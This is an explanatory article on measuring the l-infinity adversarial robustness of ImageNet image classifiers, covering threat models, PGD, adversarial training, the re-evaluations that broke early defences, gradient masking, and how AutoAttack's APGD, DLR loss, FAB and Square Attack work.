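# Ranking ImageNet models by robustness to l-infinity attacks: AutoAttack, RobustBench and how the results have been revised

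## What does robust accuracy on ImageNet measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone has slightly altered its input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that label photographs. Researchers train and test these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In its usual form, each photograph has one of 1,000 labels, many as specific as a breed of dog. RobustBench, a public leaderboard and model library, ranks ImageNet classifiers by robust accuracy, which is roughly the share of test photographs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to a small fixed amount. Nobody can generally compute that share exactly for a large network, so the published figures give the share of photographs still labelled correctly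 after particular attacks.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for an input deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. One of the networks they attacked was AlexNet, an early convolutional network (one that passes small learned filters across an image) trained on ImageNet. They started from photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their published figure "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The search succeeded on every image they tried, and many of the altered images also fooled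 networks with other settings or other training data.

Random changes are far less harmful than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, about half still got the right label, even though much smaller adversarial changes left none correct. A tester who tries only random changes can therefore miss the problem. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, 2019).

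### The threat model

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which states the limits on what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals.

For capabilities, the usual ImageNet setting is an l-infinity budget, written ε: the most by which any single pixel value may change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set it at 4/255. An image file normally stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values between 0 and 1, and 4/255, about 0.0157, is then four brightness levels. A red value of 100 may become anything from 96 to 104. At the common input size of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, a photograph holds 150,528 values, and the attacker may move all of them at once, each in its own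 direction. The images within reach make up the l-infinity ball around the original, which is really a box with 150,528 dimensions:

B_ε(x) = { x′ : |x′_j − x_j| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′_j ≤ 1, for every value j }

An attacker who keeps to whole brightness levels has nine choices for most values, which gives about 10^143,640 possible images, too many to check one by one.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation for why a change of only four brightness levels can matter. It starts with a weighted sum of n pixel values, the basic operation inside a neural network, where the weights have average magnitude m. If the attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the changes all add up and the sum grows by ε × m × n. For an ImageNet photograph at 4/255, that is about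 2,360 times m. If the signs of the changes were random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the typical shift would be only about 6 times m.

This is an argument by analogy, because a real network is not a single weighted sum. An attack based on the argument needs little computation and works, which is evidence that the argument applies to real networks. On ImageNet, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, gave to a photograph by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step of an 8-bit image.

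The main distinction in what an attacker knows is between white-box attacks, which use the model's weights and gradients, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. A gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the network's error and how quickly the error would rise. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues argue for this assumption because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse, and because a defender cannot count on keeping the design of a defence secret. Accuracy can differ greatly between the two kinds of attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. It kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and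 64% against black-box ones.

A targeted attack must produce a wrong label chosen in advance, as in the "ostrich" experiment, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) points out that targeted examples are often harder to make, so robustness to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim. The difference matters a good deal on ImageNet, where an untargeted attacker has 999 wrong labels to aim for. If the photograph shows a terrier, some of those labels are other terrier breeds. A defence that resists attacks aimed at one randomly chosen label may do much worse when the attacker only needs the model to predict a similar breed. RobustBench counts any wrong label as a failure when it measures robust accuracy.

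### From clean to robust accuracy

A classifier f gives every class c a score f(x)_c and returns the class with the highest score. Take N test images x_i with correct labels y_i, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

clean accuracy = (1/N) Σ_i 1[ argmax_c f(x_i)_c = y_i ]

robust accuracy at ε = (1/N) Σ_i min over x′ in B_ε(x_i) of 1[ argmax_c f(x′)_c = y_i ]

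The second formula takes the worst case for each image and then averages over images. An image counts as wrong if the model misclassifies even one point in its ball. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the ball includes the unaltered image. It also cannot rise as ε grows, so a robust accuracy figure can't be interpreted without its ε.

Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. In the model tables of the RobustBench software package, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a normally trained ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, at 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 4/255. For every test photograph that the network had labelled correctly, the attacks found a version within four brightness levels of the original that it mislabelled.

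### How an attack searches the ball

The basic method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that rises as the network becomes less sure of the correct label. Starting from the original image or a random point in the ball, the attacker repeats the update

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign( ∇_x L(θ, x^t, y) ) )

where θ stands for the network's weights and α for the step size. The gradient ∇_x L gives a slope for each of the 150,528 values. The update keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. Inside a box that is the best use of the budget for as long as the loss behaves like a straight line.

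The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed set. For the l-infinity ball, it does this by clipping each value, so a value that started at 100 and has reached 105 goes back to 104. With a single step of size ε from the original image, the method reduces to the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes little compute.

The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at peaks that were far apart but had very similar heights. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that their runs could have missed a few isolated, much higher peaks, and they did not test on ImageNet.

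### Upper bounds and lower bounds

An adversarial example proves that the model is not robust on that image. If an attack finds none, the model may be robust on the image or the attack may have been too weak, and the result doesn't show which. Evaluators count the image as robust in either case, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it.

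A tutorial by Croce and colleagues shows on a small scale how reported robust accuracy depends on the attack. They attack one CIFAR-10 network on the same 50 images at 8/255. Plain PGD leaves 58% correct. AutoAttack, the standard test, is a fixed set of four attacks. Its first attack leaves 54% correct, and adding the second leaves 52%. The total drop is only three images, so its size is not very informative. A weak attack can overstate robustness by far more under gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

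An attack gives an exact value for robust accuracy only when that value is zero. Robust accuracy cannot be negative, so no future attack can lower the standard ResNet-50's 0.00% on those test images.

Bounds from the other side need a proof. A certificate shows that, everywhere in the ball, the score of the correct class stays above every other score. One simple way to get it is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range from x_j − ε to x_j + ε for each pixel value and works out, layer by layer, the range that each unit's output could span. If the lowest possible score for the correct class still beats the highest possible score for every other class, the image is certified. The ranges widen at each layer, so the method often fails on images that are in fact robust. Exact verifiers exist, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the size of the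 network. The share of images with a certificate is thus a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

How tight these bounds are depends heavily on how the network was trained. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, each compare two networks that share a seven-layer design, one trained to be easy to certify and the other trained only to withstand attacks.

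| Network | Images and budget | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melis and colleagues, trained for certification | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Melis and colleagues, trained against attacks | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| De Palma, trained for certification | ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64, 1/255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |
| De Palma, trained against attacks | ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64, 1/255 | 40.30% | 25.34% | 0.0% (first 500 images) |

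The networks that look best under attack are also the ones whose robust accuracy is hardest to verify. The first network's true value lies within a range less than one percentage point wide, but the second's can only be proved to lie between roughly zero and 42%. The lower bound is roughly zero because the verifier failed to produce a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

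Certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs exist, but mostly for l2 (straight-line) distance rather than l-infinity. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) took a network's most common prediction over many noisy copies of each image, and certified 49% of ImageNet test images against any change with an l2 norm below 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) raises that to 58.2%. However, the corners of the 4/255 l-infinity box are at an l2 distance of about 6.1 from its centre. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees safety against all l-infinity attacks only if they change each value by less than about a third of one brightness level.

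Theory also limits what randomized smoothing can certify. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that the l-infinity radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, reach a similar result, showing that certifying a fixed l-infinity radius on large enough images requires so much noise that it obscures the image. RobustBench does not report lower bounds. Croce and colleagues argue that these bounds often severely underestimate robustness, and that upper bounds from attacks are usually much closer to the true value.

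### Adversarial training

The main way to obtain a non-zero figure is adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over training images (x, y), of [ max over x′ in B_ε(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is ordinary training. Each training step attacks the current network, replaces the images with the adversarial versions, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those. The next step makes new adversarial examples because the old ones were made for the earlier weights.

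PGD may miss the true maximum, so the training loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A network can therefore do well against the attack used in its training and still fail against a better one. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues report 64.02% clean and 34.96% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 76.52% and 0.00% for the standard version.

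### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Much of the evidence on attacks and defences comes from CIFAR-10, because experiments on it need little computation. Its images are 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values, and a standard ImageNet input has 49 times as many. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, compared with about 1.28 million in ImageNet. Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack also needs about eleven forward and backward passes per update, where ordinary training needs one. Even with ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma left out some planned comparisons because of the computation required.

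The budgets differ too, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues took both from earlier work, where they were meant to be small enough not to change an image's true label. Robust accuracies on the two datasets are therefore not comparable. The smaller budget does not make ImageNet the easier test, because its classifiers must distinguish a hundred times as many classes. In the weighted-sum argument, if the weights are of equal size, the amount by which an attacker can shift the sum is also proportional to the budget times the number of input values, which is about 25 times larger for ImageNet.

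## Why did early claims of ImageNet robustness fail?

At the start of 2018, ImageNet classifiers had almost no accuracy under strong white-box attacks, and earlier defenses had left error rates of about 99%, according to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). Several groups then reported much higher accuracy under attack, but within months later tests reduced most of these figures to nearly zero. The original tests had missed adversarial examples that were within the perturbation budget.

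### The first re-evaluations

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (February 2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine were said to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design rather than from what the network learns in training. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model each defence's designers had chosen. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, tested on CIFAR-10.

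Two of the seven were ImageNet defences. One resized each image at random and padded its edges before classifying it. In its designers' own tests, the strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, counting only images that the network originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% with an l-infinity budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The other defence cleaned the image first, for example by JPEG compression or by rebuilding it from patches of unaltered photographs. Its best versions had kept over 60% accuracy under an l2 budget, but Athalye and colleagues reduced the strongest of them to 0% as well.

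Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached similar results in the same month, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, with perturbations of only 2/255. They rebuilt three ImageNet defences and repeated the kind of test that each had originally passed, so their "before" figures differ a little from the published ones. Accuracy fell most for a guided denoiser, a network that tries to remove adversarial changes before the image reaches the classifier. It had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. Its supposed white-box test used adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, and in the replication of that test its accuracy was 75%. But the denoiser and classifier together form one longer network with usable gradients, and when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the whole network, accuracy fell to 0%.

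### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues published adversarial logit pairing in March 2018. Logits are the class scores that a network produces before it turns them into probabilities. Logit pairing adds to adversarial training a penalty on differences between a photograph's scores and those of its adversarial version:

training loss = J + λ · (1/m) Σ_i ‖ f(x_i) − f(x̃_i) ‖²

where J is the usual adversarial training loss, x̃_i is the adversarial version of image x_i, m is the number of images in the batch and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The idea was to tell the network that the two images are versions of one picture, which is more information than a shared label gives.

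Training took about six days on roughly 50 GPUs. Kannan and colleagues tested the network using targeted attacks of at most ten steps, with perturbations of up to 16/255. Its accuracy under attack was 27.9%, versus 3.9% for their version of adversarial training without the penalty and 0.7% for regular training.

In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*). They kept the budget of 16/255 and the targeted setting but ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

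Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from other, unreleased models, so the two figures describe different networks trained by the same method. In October 2018, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported further evidence against the method in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They lowered the accuracy of another released model, fine-tuned on a reduced version of ImageNet called Tiny ImageNet, from 31.8% to 3.6%.

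Logit pairing may still help when combined with adversarial training. When half the training images were adversarial, Mosbach and colleagues found that pairing raised Tiny ImageNet accuracy under their strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. When all of them were adversarial, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points, and clean accuracy dropped by 4.2 points. They could not tell whether these gains were real or came from a loss surface that was harder for the attack to search.

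| ImageNet defence | Budget and attack | Earlier accuracy | Later accuracy | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 2/255, untargeted | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Guided denoiser | 2/255, untargeted | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 2/255, untargeted | 36% | about 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | about 8/255, targeted | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
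| Adversarial logit pairing | 16/255, targeted | 27.9% | 0.6% (a different model) | Engstrom and colleagues |

### Feature denoising

A claim from December 2018 held up better in its own setting, but it is easy to misread. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that small changes to pixels grow into strong noise in a network's internal feature maps. They added four denoising blocks to ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network. In the best version, each block replaces each position's features with a weighted average over all positions, then combines the result with the original features. They trained the whole network on targeted PGD examples at 16/255, using 30 attack steps per update and 128 graphics processors.

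Against targeted PGD at 16/255, the network kept 55.7% accuracy after 10 steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. Accuracy barely fell between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, which suggests that this attack had nearly converged. The same network without denoising blocks kept 39.2% after 2,000 steps, so most of the robustness came from adversarial training.

The 42.6% looks as if it belongs beside modern ImageNet results, such as the 34.96% that RobustBench lists for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It doesn't, because RobustBench uses untargeted attacks at 4/255. The larger budget makes the test of Xie and colleagues harder for the network. The targeted attack makes it easier. All that follows from the definitions is

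accuracy (untargeted, 16/255) ≤ accuracy (targeted, 16/255)

accuracy (untargeted, 16/255) ≤ accuracy (untargeted, 4/255)

where each term is the true worst case. Neither line puts the two right-hand sides in order, so no conversion from one to the other is possible.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (July 2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues measured how much the setting matters. They ran an untargeted attack at 16/255 on the published denoising network, using the first 1,000 test images, and its accuracy was 7.5%. They also trained their own version for 4/255, which had 38.9% accuracy against an untargeted attack at that budget. A table could therefore list feature denoising at 42.6%, 7.5% or 38.9%.

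Athalye and colleagues reasonably recommended targeted attacks for ImageNet because confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not mean much. They added that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to argue for, yet Kannan and colleagues cited the recommendation as a reason to report only targeted results. Qin and colleagues also questioned the budget of 16/255. They found that untargeted attacks of that size seemed to add parts of other objects to the photograph, and they suspected that the budget was too large for the problem.

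### Why attacks missed adversarial examples

Early claims failed partly because the attacks used to test them ran for too few steps. Kannan and colleagues used at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. A pixel value needs eight such steps in one direction to reach the edge of a 16/255 budget, leaving at most two to change direction. That may be enough on a smooth loss surface, but when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images, they found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier, and their attacks needed more steps to succeed. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code alone lowered accuracy significantly. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though the attack on one defence needed a million.

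A badly chosen step size can keep an attack from finding the highest loss. Small steps may never get past a nearby bump in the loss, and large ones can jump over a peak. Suppose a pixel value is 100, the loss peaks at 101, and each step moves the value by four. The first step takes it to 104, where the gradient points back, and the second returns it to 100. The attack can repeat this forever without reaching the peak.

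Mosbach and colleagues showed the combined effect of these settings on a handwritten-digit network trained with logit squeezing, a related method that penalises large scores. With a budget of 76.5/255, the default 40 steps of 2.55/255 left 70.6% accuracy. Using 200 steps of 50/255 left 39.0%, and repeating that attack from 10,000 random starting points left 5.0%. Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that extra steps alone often do not help, because the loss soon levels off when the step size is fixed. To fix this, they developed Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD in AutoAttack that sets its step size automatically.

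**A saturated loss.** PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For a network with only two classes, the gradient of this loss is

∇_x L = p_w · ( ∇_x z_w − ∇_x z_y )

where z_y and z_w are the scores of the correct and wrong classes, and p_w is the probability of the wrong class. If the scores are 2 and 0, p_w is about 0.12 and the attack has a usable gradient. Now multiply every score by 100. The network still picks the same class for every possible image, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the scores are now 200 and 0, and p_w is about 10^−87. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10^−45, so the computer stores p_w as zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel value, and PGD does not move.

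Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD effective again. Another solution is to attack the difference z_w − z_y directly, since its gradient doesn't contain the vanishing factor p_w. AutoAttack's DLR loss is a version of this difference that rescaling does not affect.

**Masking learned in training.** Adversarial training with a weak attack can itself cause gradient masking. Qin and colleagues measured this by how far the loss ℓ departs from a straight-line prediction within the budget:

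γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇_x ℓ(x) |

If γ is small, the gradient at the image gives a good approximation of how the loss changes throughout the ball. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against one or two PGD steps had a γ of around 10 and 0.0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more training steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%.

Some defences clean images with operations that have no useful gradient. For example, rounding pixel values to a few levels has a slope of zero nearly everywhere, because a tiny change to the input almost never changes the rounded value. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence as designed to compute the network's output, but computed the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. This works because the cleaned image is close to the original. Uesato and colleagues attacked JPEG compression without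 computing gradients. They made small random changes to the image in opposite directions and compared the outputs to estimate which way to move.

The resizing defence randomly chooses among roughly 12,500 combinations of size and position each time it runs. Its designers attacked 21 fixed combinations at once, and the resulting images often failed to fool the network under other combinations. They thought an attack over far more combinations would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised the average result over random draws to find image changes that worked for most combinations. Accuracy was 0.0% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

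### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues published a list of symptoms along with their attacks. Carlini and colleagues expanded it into a checklist in February 2019. Evaluators should suspect gradient masking or a faulty attack if:

- a single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps
- a black-box attack, or one that doesn't use gradients, finds adversarial examples that a white-box attack misses
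- random noise within the budget finds examples that gradient-based attacks miss
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful
- an attack with no limit on the changes fails on some images
- doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy.

Some of these tests rest on simple logic. For example, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn any photograph solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a large difference in success between reasonable single-step attacks as another symptom, because it suggests that the gradient's direction is not useful.

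A defence's own published results may show signs that it was tested with too weak an attack. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven ICLR defences, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against adversarial examples copied from another model. The white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much, because it used more knowledge of the model. A better white-box attack by Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

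The symptoms do not show how much a figure overstates robustness. On the logit-squeezing network, a gradient-free attack left 54.1% accuracy where default PGD had left 70.6%. This was a clear sign that the PGD figure was too high, but Mosbach and colleagues eventually reduced accuracy to 5.0%.

Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist for evaluating defences as neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect that some useless defences would pass all of it, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences known at the time, does not meet every item. They mainly ask for adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. In a 2020 study, such attacks broke thirteen more defences. Independent checks were scarce. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing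 defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

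## How does AutoAttack work?

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that anyone could test a defence without first tuning an attack to it. They blamed many overestimates of robustness on badly chosen attack settings and evaluations that relied on PGD alone. Even some groups that tried to follow the 2019 checklist overestimated how robust their defences were. AutoAttack therefore fixes every setting in advance and runs four attacks that work in different ways. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD) with different loss functions. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients.

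### Auto-PGD

Ordinary PGD takes steps of one fixed size. APGD starts with large steps, which let it explore the whole l-infinity ball, and shortens them when progress stalls. Each iteration computes

u^(t+1) = Π( x^t + η · sign( ∇_x L(x^t) ) )

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + 0.75 · (u^(t+1) − x^t) + 0.25 · (x^t − x^(t−1)) )

where η is the current step size and Π again returns the image to the allowed set. The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second goes three quarters of the way along that step and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is called momentum. Suppose a pixel value started at 100 and has just moved up to 104, but the gradient now points down. With a step size of eight brightness levels, PGD would take the value to 96, the bottom of its range at 4/255. APGD takes it to 104 − 6 + 1 = 99.

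The initial step size is 2ε, or eight brightness levels at the usual ImageNet budget. That is enough to cross the ball in one step. APGD then reviews the step size at checkpoints w_j, which depend on the total number of iterations N:

w_j = ⌈N · (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_j)⌉, with g_1 = 0.22 and g_(j+1) = max( g_j − 0.03, 0.06 )

Here g_j is the gap before checkpoint j, as a share of the whole run. For the 100 iterations that AutoAttack uses, the checkpoints after the start come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink because short steps need less time to show whether they are working. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

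1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint.
2. The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step at each of the first seven checkpoints after the start, the step shrinks from 8 brightness levels to 1/16 of a level.

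The first condition handles the failure described earlier, where a pixel value jumps between 100 and 104 and never reaches the peak at 101. The loss can rise in only about half of those steps, so APGD keeps halving the step size until the value can settle near the peak. The second condition catches cycles that the first would miss. For example, the loss might rise slightly in three steps and lose all of that increase in the fourth, so it would have risen in 75% of the steps with no overall gain.

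Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The networks' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the PGD version that won most often (a stronger attack leaves lower accuracy). Most of the exceptions were defences that masked gradients, where PGD with a fixed step of 2ε behaved somewhat like a random search. The automatic step size is a modest improvement on well-tuned PGD, and its main advantage is that it doesn't need manual tuning.

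### The DLR loss

The choice of loss made a bigger difference. Cross-entropy can fail when a network's scores are large, as the earlier two-class example showed. With more classes, its gradient is

∇_x CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇_x z_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i ∇_x z_i

where z_i is the score of class i, p_i is its probability and y is the correct class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every factor in this formula is close to zero.

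Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss:

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i ) / ( z_π1 − z_π3 )

Here z_π1 is the highest score, z_π2 the second highest, and so on. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores means that multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant doesn't change the loss. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

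The targeted form aims at a chosen wrong class t:

Targeted-DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2 )

The denominator has to change because the target may have the third-highest score. In that case, the old denominator would make the loss on a correctly classified image exactly −1 however the pixels changed, so the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Suppose a network with four classes gives the correct class a score of 5 and the others 3, 2 and 0. A second network that multiplies all four scores by ten has the same adversarial examples.

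| Quantity | Scores 5, 3, 2, 0 | Scores 50, 30, 20, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.839 | 0.999999998 |
| Weight of the correct class in the cross-entropy gradient* | 0.161 | 0.00000002 |
| Lead of the correct class | 2 | 20 |
| DLR loss | −0.667 | −0.667 |
| Targeted DLR loss, aimed at the second class | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Targeted DLR loss, aimed at the third class | −0.75 | −0.75 |

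*Relative to the slope of the original score, so the second column includes the factor of ten.

The weight in the cross-entropy gradient falls by a factor of almost eight million. In exact arithmetic this might barely affect the attack, because an l-infinity attack uses only the sign of each slope. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds 0.999999998 to 1, so the correct class contributes nothing to the gradient. Multiplying the scores by ten again makes the other classes' probabilities too small to store, so the whole gradient becomes zero. The DLR loss is the same function of the image for all of these networks, so its gradient is the same apart from rounding.

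The Carlini–Wagner loss is the difference between the scores without the division, so it still depends on their scale. In the comparison on 43 networks, robust accuracy on a single network was up to 21 percentage points higher with this loss than with the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower. With APGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for the Carlini–Wagner loss and 48.53% for the DLR loss.

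Aiming at several wrong classes in turn strengthens the attack further. Croce and Hein tested this on an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 at 4/255. APGD reduced the model's accuracy to 32.0% with the untargeted DLR loss and five restarts, and to 27.7% with the targeted loss and nine target classes.

### FAB

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced FAB, a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. APGD instead searches for any change within a fixed budget ε that causes one. AutoAttack counts a FAB result as a success only if the change fits within ε.

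FAB treats the network as if its scores changed in straight lines around the current image. The boundary between the correct class y and another class l then becomes a flat surface, whose l-infinity distance from the current image is

distance ≈ | z_l − z_y | / Σ_j | ∂(z_l − z_y)/∂x_j |

Suppose the correct class leads by 2 and the absolute slopes in the denominator add up to 150, an average of about 0.001 for each of the 150,528 values. The estimated distance to the boundary is then 2/150, or about 3.4/255, which is within the usual budget. If the slopes add up to 100, the estimated distance is 5.1/255, which exceeds the budget.

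The attack repeats three steps:

1. It finds the closest point on the estimated boundary to the current image, and the closest point to the original photograph.
2. It moves to a weighted average of these two points, with a small overshoot to help it cross the real boundary. Including the point near the original stops the search from drifting away.
3. If the network misclassifies the new image, FAB saves it if it is the closest adversarial example so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches for a closer one.

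At the end, a short search along the line between the best adversarial example and the original usually shortens the change a little more.

FAB is also unaffected by scale, because multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both parts of its distance formula by ten. This helped against a CIFAR-10 network trained with a new loss function. PGD on cross-entropy left the network with 90.2% accuracy at 8/255. When Croce and Hein divided the scores by a million, PGD left 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced that to 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without any adjustment.

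FAB still needs useful gradients, and it is not always stronger than PGD. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes, PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 26.91% under l-infinity attacks, and FAB reduced it to 27.83%. However, a single FAB run gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, while PGD needs a new run for each.

The original version of FAB requires too much computation for full ImageNet. To find the nearest boundary, it needs the slope of all 1,000 class scores with respect to every pixel value, or about 150 million numbers per image at each iteration. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen class, so the computation does not grow with the number of classes. Any wrong label still counts as a success.

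### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a black-box attack that uses only the model's class scores. The attack first covers the photograph with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering every colour value by ε. It then picks a random square and, for each of the three colour channels, randomly sets the change across the square to +ε or −ε. If this shrinks the correct class's lead, the attack keeps the new square. Otherwise, it discards the square and tries another.

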